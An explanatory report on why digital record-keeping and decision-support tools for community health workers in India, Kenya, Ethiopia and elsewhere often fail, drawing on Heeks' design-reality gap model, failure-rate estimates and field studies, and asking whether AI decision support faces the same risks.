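# Why digital health systems for community health workers have failed, and whether AI decision support will fail the same way

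## Who are frontline health workers, and what tools are they given?

Frontline health workers provide first-contact care but are not doctors. They range from village volunteers to the diploma-trained staff of small clinics. Community health workers are the closest to households. They are usually women with brief training and low or no pay, and each serves the area where she lives. Many countries depend on them because professional staff are scarce. The World Health Organization recommends at least 44.5 doctors, nurses and midwives for every 10,000 people. *Community health workers and Covid-19* (Salve, Raven and colleagues, 2023) reports about 27 in India, 11 in Kenya and 3 in Ethiopia.

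For more than two decades, governments and donors have given these workers digital registers, visit trackers and advice tools. Workers abandoned or worked around many of them, and others made no measurable difference. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools are now reaching the same workers and the clinic staff nearest them. Whether these also fail depends partly on what each worker is allowed to do for a patient, how she earns money and who wants the data she collects.

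### The workers

Six groups recur in the evidence, and they differ a good deal.

| Worker | Training | Pay | Authority to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited Social Health Activist (ASHA), India | About three weeks, then further modules | Fixed monthly incentive plus a payment per task | Gives basic medicines; otherwise refers |
| Anganwadi worker, India | One month | Monthly honorarium | Gives food supplements and monitors growth; does not treat illness |
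| Auxiliary nurse-midwife, India | 18 months | Government salary | Provides immunisation, family planning, and maternal and child care |
| Community health promoter, Kenya | About three months | Monthly stipend | Mostly refers; tests for and treats malaria in some places |
| Community health extension worker, Nigeria | Three-year licensed diploma | Salary | Gives basic curative care, in principle under a nurse or doctor |
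| Clinical officer, Kenya | Three-year diploma and a one-year internship | Salary | Diagnoses and prescribes |

India has roughly 983,000 ASHAs, according to *Community health worker payment processes*. Each should cover 1,000 people, though the number ranges from 285 in Arunachal Pradesh to 1,241 in Bihar. An ASHA's main task is to bring people to services, especially for pregnancy care, birth and immunisation. *Social Security for ASHA Workers in Kerala* (2025), from India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, classes ASHAs as "community health volunteers", so they receive incentives instead of a wage. In 2025 the central government raised the fixed monthly incentive from 2,000 to 3,500 rupees (Onmanorama, 2025). States may add their own money, and Delhi recently doubled its monthly incentive to 6,000 rupees (Business Standard, 2026). The rest of an ASHA's income depends on completed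 tasks, so a record of her work can also be a claim for payment.

The Anganwadi worker runs a village preschool and nutrition centre. She works under a different ministry, Women and Child Development. It pays her a central honorarium of 4,500 rupees a month, last raised in October 2018, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Pays Rs 600 Monthly Top-Up to Anganwadi Workers*. The auxiliary nurse-midwife works from a health sub-centre, the lowest level of the rural public health system, and supports the other two workers. The same pregnant woman can therefore appear in records kept by three workers under two ministries.

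Kenya has 107,000 community health promoters, according to Capital FM's *Govt to insure 107,000 Community Health Promoters under SHA this month* (2026). *Enablers and barriers to Electronic Community Health Information System (eCHIS) usage* (Kagiri, Wagacha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national government pays each of them 2,500 shillings a month (about 19 US dollars) and that the counties pay a similar sum. The conditions a promoter may treat depend on where she lives. *Implementing community case management of malaria* (Waweru, Kiti and colleagues, 2026) found that promoters at ten pilot sites in Kilifi, a coastal county, tested for malaria and handed out the drugs. Promoters elsewhere in the county had a thermometer and paracetamol, and they sent everyone with a fever to the clinic.

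Nigeria's community health extension workers and Kenya's clinical officers are not lay community workers, though the first title may suggest otherwise. (Kenya has also used "community health extension worker" for the supervisors of its volunteers, a different job.) Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* that in rural Nigeria an extension worker may in practice be the main provider at a public clinic. Kenya's clinical officers see patients, order tests and write prescriptions much as a general doctor would. Much of the evidence on AI comes from these two groups, and it does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, advice to change an antibiotic is useful to a worker who may prescribe one, but an ASHA can do little with it except refer the patient.

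### From a home visit to the ministry

When a child at one of the Kilifi pilot sites has a fever, the family calls the promoter, or she finds the child on a routine round. She enters the household in a paper register, form MOH 513, and again in the electronic community health information system (eCHIS), a government phone app. About 95% of promoters use eCHIS, according to *An exploration of the successful scale-up* (Ireri, Waiganjo and colleagues, 2025). The promoter writes the fever and other symptoms in a second paper book, the treatment and tracking register MOH 521. She weighs the child because the dose depends on age and weight.

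A baby under eight months, or a child with signs of severe malaria, goes straight to the clinic. For anyone else, the promoter does a rapid test on a drop of blood. If the test is negative, she refers the child for further tests. If it is positive, she gives the first dose herself, watches in case the child vomits, explains how to take the remaining tablets and comes back three days later.

Different people need different parts of this record. The promoter needs the name, the test result and the date of the return visit, which the app can turn into a task list. The clinic needs the reason for a referral, and the promoter needs to hear back from the clinic, which often did not happen in Kilifi. The promoter's supervisor, a community health assistant, needs to know which households she has visited and whether her monthly figures add up. The sub-county malaria coordinator wants the numbers of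 people tested and found positive, to spot clusters of cases. Whoever restocks the promoters needs the number of tests and tablets used. World Friends, the charity that supported the pilot, had its own digital form.

From the sub-county the totals go into a national database. Kenya built its database on DHIS2, which *Strengthening health information systems and inherent statistical outputs for improved malaria control* describes as a free, web-based program for collecting and analysing health statistics. *Community-Based Health Information Systems in Africa*, a review of 55 studies from 27 countries, found that data reach the national database in two ways. Either supervisors add up the workers' paper forms and staff at a district or county office type in the totals, or the workers' phones send the entries directly. Some workers in Ethiopia and Ghana had to report both on paper and by phone.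 Ministries use the totals for annual reports and policy, and funders use them to decide where money goes.

The people, forms, software and routines along this route make up a health information system. The promoter and the clinic need to know which child a record describes, but officials higher up mostly need counts. A ministry can therefore get good totals from a system that does little to help the promoter who enters the data.

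### The tools

Most of the software given to workers is for data capture and tracking. It stores what they enter, lists who is due for a visit and adds up the monthly report. *A tale of ‘politics and stars aligning’* (Singh, Scott and colleagues, 2021) studied five tools that had spread widely in India. One of them, ANMOL, is a tablet app in which auxiliary nurse-midwives record pregnancies and infants and see a list of pending tasks. Another, the Common Application Software, replaced 10 of the 11 paper registers that Anganwadi workers kept. Its companion app let a supervisor compare the performance of 10 to 20 centres. Anganwadi workers now have a different app, Poshan Tracker, for the same registers.

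Decision support tools take facts about a patient and return advice on diagnosis, treatment, referral or the next visit. A rule-based tool follows fixed if-then steps that people wrote, usually from a clinical guideline. For example, the World Health Organization's guideline for sick children defines fast breathing as 50 or more breaths a minute in an infant of 2 to 11 months, and 40 or more in a child of one to four years. The worker enters the child's age and breath count, and the tool classifies the child. The same entries always produce the same advice, and anyone can trace which rule produced it. But the tool can't advise on a problem its writers left out, and a miscount can produce the wrong advice. Many products combine functions. TeCHO+, in the Indian state of Gujarat, combines record-keeping with a digital checklist for home visits, and Kenya's eCHIS also includes some decision support.

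AI decision support replaces some or all of the written rules with patterns that a computer has extracted from examples. An image classifier learns from pictures that experts have labelled, such as photographs of retinas with and without diabetic damage. It then gives each new picture a score, and the tool advises referral if the score is above a cut-off chosen by the designers. Lowering the cut-off catches more sick people (higher sensitivity) but sends more healthy people on unnecessary journeys (lower specificity).

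A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that takes questions and gives answers in free text. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks a likely one, adds it and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings. Developers first adjust these so that the model predicts existing text well, then adjust them again to favour answers that people or automatic checks have rated highly. The settings come to encode a great deal of medical knowledge. Abaluck and colleagues note that LLMs have performed about as well as general physicians on written tests and in simulated consultations. But the same process can produce a correct dose or a wrong one, and the wrong one may be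 worded just as confidently. Developers can lower the risk of such errors by supplying the national guideline along with the question, but they cannot eliminate that risk. The answer also depends on what the health worker types. If she misses the signs of a child's laboured breathing, or leaves them out, the model may give advice that would be sound only for a healthier child.

Workers can ask an LLM a question by typing it into a phone. An LLM can also be built into the clinic's records system, as in the Nigerian study, where the extension worker drafted a care plan, received the LLM's comments on it and decided what to change.

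### How to read the trials

A randomised trial assigns the tool at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. Randomising individual patients is awkward with decision support, because a clinician who learns something from the tool while treating one patient will probably treat comparison patients differently too. A cluster-randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning whole groups, such as villages or all of one clinician's patients, to the tool or to usual care.

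*Digital communication between mothers and community health workers to support neonatal health* is the protocol for a Kenyan trial of text messaging. Workers in every cluster had two and a half days of training on eCHIS, a phone app, and a half-day clinical refresher. Those in the intervention clusters had one more day of training, on the messaging. If newborns in the intervention clusters did better, the app and the refresher could not explain the difference, because both groups had them.

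A trial can measure what the worker did, such as writing a correct prescription (a process measure), or what happened to the patient, such as recovery, admission or death (a patient outcome). Process measures are quicker to collect and usually need fewer patients, but a correct prescription doesn't help the patient if the clinic has run out of the drug.

Patients of the same clinician form a cluster and tend to resemble one another, so each additional patient in a cluster adds less information than one from elsewhere would. The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With 40 patients per clinician and an ICC of 0.02, the design effect is 1.78, so 2,000 patients provide only as much information as about 1,120 independent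 ones.

Many trials report an odds ratio for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients under usual care are still ill after two weeks, compared with 160 of 1,000 whose clinicians had the tool. The odds are 200/800 = 0.25 and 160/840 = 0.19, and dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.76. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Here a ratio below 1 is the better result because the event is a bad one, whereas for correct prescriptions a ratio above 1 would be better.

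An odds ratio compares odds rather than risks. In this example, the share of patients still ill fell from 20% to 16%, a drop of one fifth, while the odds of still being ill fell by 24%. The two measures nearly agree for rare events, but for common ones the odds ratio makes the change look larger. If correct prescriptions rise from 60% to 75%, the odds ratio is 2, although the share of correct prescriptions has grown by only a quarter.

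The 95% confidence interval around the ratio gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Over many repeated trials, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. If the 2,000 patients in the example were independent of one another, the interval would run from 0.61 to 0.96. That excludes 1, the value for no effect, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for the difference between the groups. The clustering described above widens the interval to between 0.56 and 1.03. This range includes no effect, but it also includes a 44% cut in the odds of staying ill, so an interval that includes 1 does not prove that a tool is useless.

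## How often do health information systems fail, and what explains it?

Some health information systems never work, and others work only for a time, only in one district, or only for the officials who read the totals and not for the workers who enter the data. The failure rate depends on which of these outcomes count as failures. *Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail* (Heeks, Mundy and Salazar, 1999) distinguished four kinds of failure, and Richard Heeks's later work became the most widely used account of why such systems fail in poorer countries.

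### Four kinds of failure

A total failure is a system that an organisation either never uses or abandons at once. The London Ambulance Service's computerised dispatch system, for example, broke down within hours of its launch, and crews could not reach emergencies in time.

In a partial failure, the system runs but misses major goals or has serious unwanted results. For example, the University of Virginia Medical Center got its information system three years late and at three times the original estimate. The category is so wide that it could include both a late, expensive system that helps patients and one that arrives on time and on budget but changes nothing about their care.

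In a sustainability failure, a system succeeds at first but lapses after a year or so. For example, some British hospitals got "case mix" systems fully working under the National Health Service's Resource Management Initiative. These systems linked patients' treatment to its cost. Staff used them without much enthusiasm, and the hospitals eventually switched them off.

A replication failure works at the pilot site but not elsewhere. Heeks and colleagues named no single case, though they remarked that health informatics conferences are full of pilots that will soon disappear. *Beyond Pilotitis*, a study of China and Uganda, describes the pattern in digital health: many tools won over a substantial number of providers and patients but never gained the acceptance they needed to become part of a national health system. (Uganda's health ministry, faced with a crowd of unconnected pilots, halted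 new ones in 2012.)

An evaluation six months after launch can detect a total failure but is too early to detect a sustainability failure. A study at one site can't detect a replication failure. A system can therefore produce good results in a short pilot and still fail in either of the last two ways.

Some cases fit none of the four. *Design-Reality Gap Analysis of Health Information Systems Failure* (Makumbani and Tsibolane, 2024) describes a South African public hospital whose records system dated from 1999 and crashed in November 2022. The hospital recovered data only from April 2017 onwards, and staff had to re-enter 177,000 patients by hand. The crash was a disaster, but the system had supported the hospital's daily work for two decades, and an evaluator in 2010 would probably have called it a success.

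Whether a system counts as a failure also depends on who is judging it. The Communication Initiative, a network that summarises development research, describes a dispute over England's Summary Care Record, a national project to share key facts from patients' records. When early findings came out, critics took missed milestones as evidence of failure. Missed milestones show that a project is late, but they are weak evidence of whether the finished record helps doctors treat patients.

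### The published failure rates

The best-known figures are for e-government projects, which include government digital systems for health as well as for other uses, such as land registers and tax payments. In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003), Heeks estimated that about 35% of such projects in developing countries were total failures, 50% were partial failures and 15% were successes. In *The Origins of Failure* (2016), Masiero described the estimate as based on survey data and noted that there was no more recent one.

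Similar figures have appeared since. The Conversation's *Digital government isn't working in the developing world. Here's why* puts total failures among digital government projects in general at 30%, partial failures at 50–60% and successes at under 20%. Peixoto, a governance specialist at the World Bank, attributes the "fewer than 20 percent" to the Bank's *Digital Dividends* report. The figures are so close to Heeks's that they may be largely the same estimate, rounded, in which case they do not confirm it. The Conversation also defines partial failures as projects that overran their budgets or missed their deadlines, so a project could count as a partial failure and still serve the people it was meant for.

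Other estimates are no firmer. Duquenoy, in *E-government*, gives a failure rate of 60–80% and attributes it to the United Nations' public administration network. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, discussed a World Bank report in which only about 30% of projects to widen access to communications had succeeded. One reader objected that a project that meets half its goals has failed in a different way from one that meets 1% of them, a distinction that a single percentage doesn't show.

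Most of the evidence on how often health information systems fail is expert opinion. Heeks and colleagues quoted one author who cited studies in which half of all computer-based information systems failed, and another who saw "a clutch of failures" behind every documented success. Their one actual count came from a single programme in a rich country, the Resource Management Initiative, under which fewer than 30% of British hospitals ever got their nursing information systems fully operational. Ikwunne, Hederman and Wall (2023) write in *DECENT* that most mobile health systems in poorer countries fail to last and spread, but they give no number. Their own evidence is six interviews about apps for community health workers in Sierra Leone, which can suggest why workers lose interest in an app but not how often apps fail.

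Heeks (2006), in *Health information systems*, found the data on success and failure rates "weak" and concluded only that failure was, on the best estimate then available, an important problem. The evidence supports little more than that. None of these figures is a failure rate for community health workers' tools. To calculate one, researchers would need a list of every tool launched in a given place and period, a definition of failure, and a date on which to apply it.

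Publication bias in both directions makes it harder to estimate the failure rate from published cases. Organisations like to present their successes, usually early, while the pilot still has money and attention. A summary of Heeks's work by The Communication Initiative notes that agencies hesitate to publicise failures because they fear for their funding. Researchers, however, often look for failures. *E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries* (Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka, 2021) drew on 64 studies. Four of its eight search phrases contained the word "failure", three asked about barriers, challenges or issues, and one asked about success. This was a sensible way to collect causes of failure, but the resulting sample can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

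Selective publication can greatly distort the apparent failure rate. Suppose that 40 of 100 projects fail. If researchers publish half of the successes and a quarter of the failures, the literature will contain 30 successes and 10 failures, an apparent failure rate of 25%. If they publish a quarter of the successes and half of the failures, it will contain 15 successes and 20 failures, a rate of 57%. A reader who doesn't know whether successes or failures are more likely to be published can't tell whether the true rate is higher or lower than the apparent one.

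### The design-reality gap

Heeks attributes failure to the design-reality gap (called the conception–reality gap in the 1999 paper), which is the difference between the assumptions designers build into a system and the conditions where people use it. Designers assume, for example, that the user has a network connection, that she has time to type while the patient waits, and that someone wants the data. The larger the gap, the more has to change for the system to work, and the higher the risk that it won't.

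The model measures the gap on seven dimensions, abbreviated as ITPOSMO. Heeks and colleagues illustrated the dimensions with two health projects. ComputerLink connected 26 people living at home with AIDS to one another and to an electronic encyclopaedia about the disease. Each person used the system about 300 times in six months. The other project was an expert system for colonoscopy, an early form of decision support, which a British hospital abandoned at the pilot stage.

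| Dimension | ComputerLink (succeeded) | Colonoscopy system (abandoned) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Patients could look up facts or ask each other | Produced statistics that few people wanted |
| Technology | Basic computers and existing connections | Needed much more powerful equipment than the hospital had |
| Processes | Supported the ways patients already sought information | Automated many decisions that staff made themselves |
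| Objectives and values | Offered contact and information that patients wanted | Medical staff feared automation; senior managers had other priorities |
| Staffing and skills | Needed one nurse now and then, and few new skills | Hard for the available staff to use |
| Management and structures | Fitted into existing services | Little gap |
| Other resources (time and money) | Equipment cost about US$350 per patient | Slow and expensive to run |

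Technology is only one of the seven dimensions. The colonoscopy system would still have had most of its problems if the hospital had bought better computers.

Heeks and colleagues described three situations that tend to produce large gaps. One arises when a rational design doesn't match how people behave. For example, the law required nurses in a North American intensive care unit to complete and record a full assessment of each patient within the first 90 minutes of a shift. When a patient was critically ill, nurses gave care first and wrote the assessment later, which the paper form allowed. But the unit's new computer system logged the time of every entry in a document that could serve as legal evidence. Nurses coped in various ways, including not using the system.

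Staff do not always have as good a reason as the nurses did. Heeks and colleagues cite research in which 20–50% of major treatment decisions made little or no use of the evidence. A tool that accommodated those habits would fit how staff work but would not help patients. This is a particular problem for decision support, which is meant to change decisions. The 1999 paper places it at the opposite end of a scale from word processing, because it works only if the organisation already has, or will accept, the orderly information and procedures its designers assumed. Free-text entry and audio input bring a system closer to ordinary practice, and the same argument would apply to large language models.

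Large gaps also appear when public services adopt systems or methods from the private sector. Public hospitals tend to have older equipment, less money and weaker administration than private ones, and they treat more poor patients. Strategic information systems planning, a technique from private business, assumes that an organisation has one agreed set of objectives and makes decisions without politics. Heeks and colleagues blame this kind of mismatch for the cancellation of an information systems plan at Wessex Regional Health Authority in England, which wasted an estimated £20 million.

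The remaining situation is the transfer of a system from one country to another. An aid-funded project in the Philippines introduced a field health information system based on a Western model. Its designers assumed that skilled programmers and project managers and sound infrastructure would be available, and that health staff would need the same kinds of reports as an American health organisation. All of these assumptions were wrong, and the system failed.

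The British nursing systems were used in public hospitals, but suppliers had built them for private American hospitals, which charge the costs of care to individual patients. The software required a written care plan for each patient. British nurses generally did not write care plans, so using the software took them longer than their old methods. It also could not handle the complexity of real rosters, and nursing sisters continued to draw these up at home.

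Heeks and colleagues admit that their contrasts between sectors and countries are stereotypes, and that conditions vary enormously within one country. For community health workers, differences between the capital and the village may matter more than those between sectors or countries. A national ministry can commission an app from a local firm and still misjudge how much time a village worker has for typing.

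There still needs to be some gap between a system's design and current reality, because a system that matched reality exactly would change nothing. Larger changes carry more risk and can bring larger benefits, though they do not always. Heeks and colleagues describe a British hospital where a patient record system succeeded. Its designers had deliberately kept changes to culture, work processes, information and finance small. They also suggest "freezing" a dimension, for instance by leaving the technology alone while staff reorganise the work. A ministry that wants health workers to treat sick children differently could keep their existing phones and forms and concentrate on changing the treatment.

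### Scoring a vaccination register

Heeks turned the model into a procedure for assessing risk. For each dimension, the assessor gives a score from 0 (the design matches reality) to 10 (the design requires complete and radical change), then adds up the seven scores. The maximum is 70. Heeks's guidance links the total to a likely outcome, assuming that nobody acts to close the gaps:

| Total | Likely outcome |
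|---|---|
| 0–14 | May well succeed |
| 15–28 | Might be a partial failure |
| 29–42 | Might fail totally, or might well be a partial failure |
| 43–56 | May well fail |
| 57–70 | Will almost certainly fail |

In an invented example, a health ministry wants village workers to record children's vaccinations in a phone app, which a donor will fund for two years. The ministry will keep the paper register as a precaution.

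| Dimension | What the design assumes | What happens in the villages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Workers can fill in 24 items per child, including an identity number | Workers need the name, the next vaccine and the date; many infants have no number | 5 |
| Technology | Phones connect every day | There is a signal only near the main road | 6 |
| Processes | Workers enter each dose as they give it | They vaccinate 40 children in a morning, write up the paper register, then copy it into the app at home | 9 |
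| Objectives and values | Workers want complete data | They want to miss no child and to finish by early afternoon | 5 |
| Staffing and skills | Two days of training are enough | Most workers manage, and a few rely on their children | 4 |
| Management and structures | Supervisors check the app weekly | Their own managers still ask for the paper totals | 7 |
| Other resources | The district will pay for data and repairs after two years | The district has no budget for either | 8 |

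The total is 44, so the app "may well fail". Suppose the ministry abolishes the paper register. Workers no longer write everything twice, though they still make their entries after the session, so the gap in processes falls from 9 to 4 and the total falls to 39, one band lower. Here the ministry has narrowed the gap by changing reality, but it could instead have changed the design, for example by letting workers photograph the paper page. Either way, the remaining risk is considerable, and most of it has nothing to do with the software. The district still has no money for repairs, and the supervisors' managers would have to stop asking for paper totals that no longer exist.

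The exercise is useful mainly because it makes someone find out what happens in the villages. The total score is much less reliable. A slightly more optimistic assessor who scored each dimension one point lower would have reached 37 instead of 44. That would move the project into a lower risk band, as abolishing the paper register did, even though nothing about the project had changed. The bands divide the scale into five nearly equal parts, so they look more like a rule of thumb than something fitted to the outcomes of past projects.

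Adding up the scores also assumes that a good fit on one dimension makes up for a bad fit on another. An app that suited its users perfectly in six respects would score 10 out of 70, which is labelled "may well succeed", even if nobody in the district could charge a phone.

The score also depends on whose reality the assessor uses. The official who ordered the app will get the totals he wanted, so for him the information gap might be 1, but it might be 8 for a worker who types in 24 items to get back three. Heeks was aware of the problem. The study questions in *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries* include whose design and whose reality the gap involves, and whether the seven dimensions are "necessary and sufficient", as the 1999 paper had said.

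### A system that people used and that still failed

Masiero's criticism is based on a food programme in the Indian state of Kerala, where poor households with a valid ration card can buy subsidised rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene. In August 2010 an estimated 600,000 applications for cards were pending. The state launched an online system the next month. People applied at government telecentres, and their applications went to the Rationing Inspector's office in the capital, where a small staff handled the whole state.

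Between November 2011 and September 2012, Masiero conducted 126 interviews about the programme and its computerisation. By her account, online applications had almost entirely replaced paper ones and were among the services people most often requested at the telecentres. Applying online spared people the long queues at the old offices, but they still waited a long time for their cards. This was because applications had always been delayed at the inspector's office, and the new system had done very little to change how that office worked.

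Masiero calls this an expectation failure, a term she takes from the information systems researcher Kalle Lyytinen. The system is complete and people use it, but it does not achieve what they expected. Heeks's category of partial failure is broad enough to include such a case. Kerala also had a gap in objectives, as his model would predict, because people wanted cards sooner and the design only made it easier to apply for them. Masiero objects that identifying this gap does not explain why the designers left it there.

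She considered seven possible causes: informational, technological, financial, organisational, cultural, historical and institutional. Ignorance was unlikely, since the designers had worked closely with the department that ran the inspector's office. Lack of technology or money was also unlikely. Less technologically advanced states already had similar software, and staff at the agency that built the system said automating the office would have cost no more than other tools Kerala was buying. The inspector's staff were wary of the software, but nobody had trained them, and Masiero gives this less weight. She thinks the main reason was political. Telecentres were more visible to voters than back-office software, an election was due in 2011, and Kerala's citizens were used to dealing directly with the state.

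The evidence for the political motive is mostly circumstantial, and Masiero had users' reports of delays but no government survey of the results. Still, her distinction matters in practice, because field visits can help designers who don't know how people work, but not those who already know and whose employer prefers something visible. *Assessment of e-government projects*, an article on large Indian systems, reached a compatible conclusion. It found gap analysis useful but inadequate, and recommended also studying the interests of a system's suppliers and intended beneficiaries.

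The vaccination register could fail in the same way. Even if the ministry fixes everything in the table, and the workers like the app and record every child accurately, children will still miss doses if the clinic keeps running out of vaccine.

### Can the model predict failure?

Heeks (2006) proposed using the model both to explain failures afterwards and to assess risk in advance, and piloted it as a risk assessment. Lessa, Negash and Belachew note in *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success* that most other researchers have applied it afterwards. They instead applied it partway through a project, to a land information system in an Ethiopian city. The system had made records quicker to find, but it was incomplete, and officials sometimes bypassed it for personal gain. Using the model partway through a project is a reasonable way to decide what to repair, but this study does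 not test the model's predictions, because the researchers already knew that the project had partly failed.

Hindsight may make the model look better than it is. Nyansiro and colleagues sorted 181 root causes of failure under its seven dimensions, which seem broad enough to fit almost any cause. An analyst who already knows that a project failed will nearly always find a gap to blame.

The South African hospital shows how easily this can happen. Makumbani and Tsibolane interviewed eight staff after the crash. Doctors had found the system time-consuming. Clerks had struggled each morning to read the details nurses had written overnight, and they had to group patients by category by hand. Yet the hospital had used the system for two decades, so these gaps had not been enough to end it. A gap in skills was the more likely cause. Nobody at the hospital understood the system's operating system,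 Linux, and the supplier's contract had expired. The hospital also relied on a provincial office in Johannesburg for its backups. In 1999, with the supplier still under contract, an assessor might have rated the gap in staffing and skills as low. Makumbani and Tsibolane rated it as high, but they were writing after the crash, and of the other dimensions they rated only objectives as low.

A fair test of the model would start before launch. Two or more assessors would independently score a set of projects, having decided in advance what counts as failure and when to check for it. The scores would also have to predict outcomes more accurately than simply assuming every project will fail. Heeks estimates that 85% of e-government projects fail totally or partially, so by his estimate that assumption would be right 85% of the time. The model can do better only if it can identify projects in the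 other 15%. None of the studies above tested this, and until someone does, the seven dimensions are more useful as questions than the total score is as a forecast. For example, a ministry that discovers its workers are recording everything twice can address that problem whatever the other six scores are.

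## What happens when a tool does not fit the working day?

Health workers who are given a digital tool often have to keep the paper register as well, so an app meant to replace paper becomes an extra task. PATH's *Primary Health Care Operational Data Landscape Review* (2025) found that community health workers' digital systems in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Kenya mostly ran alongside compulsory paper reporting. PATH, a global health organisation, interviewed people in Burkina Faso and Ethiopia but relied on documents for Kenya.

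Poor fit is common across rich countries, well beyond the British hospitals that Heeks and colleagues described. *Factors that influence the implementation of e-health* (Ross, Stevenson and colleagues, 2016) covers 44 reviews of digital health systems, mostly from North America and Europe. More than half of the reviews named compatibility, roughly how well a system suits existing work, as a factor in whether organisations managed to introduce it. Community health workers have fewer alternatives when a tool fails than hospital nurses, who can usually find another computer if theirs is slow. If a community health worker's battery runs out an hour's walk from the nearest socket, she has only her notebook to work with.

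### How double entry leads to non-use

The most detailed account comes from Ethiopia, where nearly 40,000 health extension workers provide preventive and basic curative care at village health posts and in people's homes. All of them are women and salaried government employees. Since 2008 they have kept a family folder for each household, a paper pouch with a card for every family member. In 2018 the health ministry launched a tablet app to replace the folders. The app is called eCHIS, like Kenya's system, but the two are separate.

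In May 2022, Bogale, Teklehaimanot and colleagues interviewed 54 people in six Ethiopian regions for *Barriers, facilitators and motivators of electronic community health information system use* (2023). Thirty were health extension workers, and the rest were supervisors, technicians and district officials.

The extra work began when the ministry instructed workers to update the paper folder first and then copy it into the tablet. The app also covered only part of their job, because the ministry was releasing it in five stages and the last three were still in pilots. Workers who were allowed to stop using paper for the first two stages still had to carry it for everything else.

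Using the tablet in front of a patient was often impractical. One worker said the tablet was so slow that she spent a long time with clients without getting anything done on it, so she wrote the details on paper and transferred them later. Another recorded households on paper during the day and typed them in at home after work.

When health workers leave data entry until the evening, the app can do little for the patient. A reminder that a child is due for a vaccine, or advice to refer a pregnant woman, appears after the visit is over. By then, entering the data mainly benefits the people who read the reports, so it is easy to skip on a busy day.

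The data then arrive late or not at all. Some workers travelled to a district office or a hotel with Wi-Fi to send their records, and others left the tablet connected overnight. A supervisor said that workers in one district sent their tablets to town for charging, which could take two days. A worker elsewhere lost the records of about 110 households because she had no working SIM card. The app sometimes restarted by itself and erased what the worker had just typed.

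Supervisors can't manage staff with records like these, so they have a reason to keep asking for paper, which in turn gives workers a reason to prioritize it. The evidence for this last step is weaker than for the others, because Bogale and colleagues spoke to each person only once and did not follow a district from launch to abandonment. In Kenya, however, Kagiri and colleagues found that conflicting totals on two official dashboards had made staff distrust the data.

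Neither team timed the extra work, but an invented example shows how much it depends on whether the app replaces paper. Suppose a worker makes 12 visits a day and spends five minutes on the paper record for each, an hour in all. If an app takes eight minutes per visit and replaces the paper, her recording time rises by 36 minutes a day. If she has to do both, it rises by 96 minutes. If the developers cut the app's time to four minutes per visit, replacing the paper would save her 12 minutes a day, but if she still had to fill in the paper record, even this faster app would add 48 minutes to her day.

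Digital entry is not always slower. Community health workers in a nutrition trial in Bangladesh said recording enrolments, consent and supplement stocks on a tablet made their tasks easier and faster, according to *Feasibility of Employing mHealth in Delivering Preventive Nutrition Interventions*. This was their impression rather than a measured result, and a trial's forms may be simpler than a health ministry's.

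Weekly disease reports also took time away from consultations and preventive care, according to clinic staff in *Stakeholder's perception of the health information system performance in Burkina Faso* (Diallo, Schiøler and colleagues, 2023). Staff also found the community workers' reports hard to produce because they required so much detail. In 2017, seven of the 15 districts studied entered none of these community reports in the national database. By 2019 every district was entering some, but three that had entered nearly all of them in 2018 entered only 45% to 62%. Strikes disrupted reporting late in 2019, so workload can't fully explain the fall.

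### Ethiopia: nearly everyone accepts the app, and half use it

A related team, Bogale, Willems and colleagues (2023), surveyed 587 health extension workers in the same six regions and the same two weeks of May 2022 for *Acceptability and use of the electronic community health information system*. They picked 25 districts at random, included the health posts there that had used eCHIS for at least three months, and chose one worker at each post by lottery. About 94% of those surveyed had been trained on the app.

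The researchers measured acceptance with four statements about intending to use eCHIS, and between 94.4% and 97.4% of workers agreed or strongly agreed with each one. But only 50.1% said they "always" or "frequently" used eCHIS in their routine work. The true share was probably between 45% and 55%, allowing for the clustering that the researchers assumed when they planned the survey.

Workers can accept eCHIS without using it, and the wording of the survey questions widens this gap. Two of the four acceptance statements ask the worker to suppose that she has access to eCHIS. A worker whose tablet has spent a month at the repair shop can honestly agree with both and still report that she never uses it. In the researchers' statistical model, the standardised link between intention and use was 0.297, which means that differences in intention accounted for only about 9% of the variation in use.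 This is partly because almost everyone agreed with the statements, so intention varied little. The result also suggests that a ministry would gain little by persuading workers of the app's merits, since they were already persuaded.

The 50.1% is an imperfect measure of how consistently workers used the tool as intended. A worker who copied every paper record into the tablet each evening could truthfully answer "always". Workers may also have exaggerated their use to an interviewer, particularly because several of the researchers were from John Snow, Inc. (JSI), a consulting organisation that was helping the ministry introduce the app. But someone who used eCHIS for every service it covered might have answered "sometimes", because much of her work was not yet in it.

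The interviews suggest several reasons for the low use besides double entry. Only 9% of people in rural areas had electricity, and the ministry's power banks ran down quickly. First-stage training was meant to last six days, but some sessions lasted four and skipped material. One group of workers trained in 2021 but did not start using the app until 2022. Some workers kept their tablets at home for fear of theft, which had made one worker liable for about 8,000 birr.

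There were also too few workers. In one locality, two of them served 8,000 households. If we assume that registering a household takes 15 minutes, registering them all would take 2,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days for each worker, not counting time spent walking or treating patients. Another worker was taking part in seven health campaigns at the time.

Ethiopia's paper system also had problems before the tablets came. Only 55% of 343 health posts were implementing it in 2019, according to *The Effect of Community Health Information System on Health Care Services Utilization*. That figure is a share of health posts, so it is not directly comparable with a share of workers.

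Some evidence suggests the app helped despite patchy use. *Effect of digitizing Community Health Information System* (Tiruneh, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) used a 2024 survey to compare women in rural districts with and without eCHIS, adjusting for differences such as education, wealth and distance to a clinic. The share of children with all basic vaccinations was 14.6 percentage points higher in the eCHIS districts, and the share of births in a health facility was 8.9 points higher. Contraceptive use was also higher, but there was no clear difference in antenatal or postnatal care.

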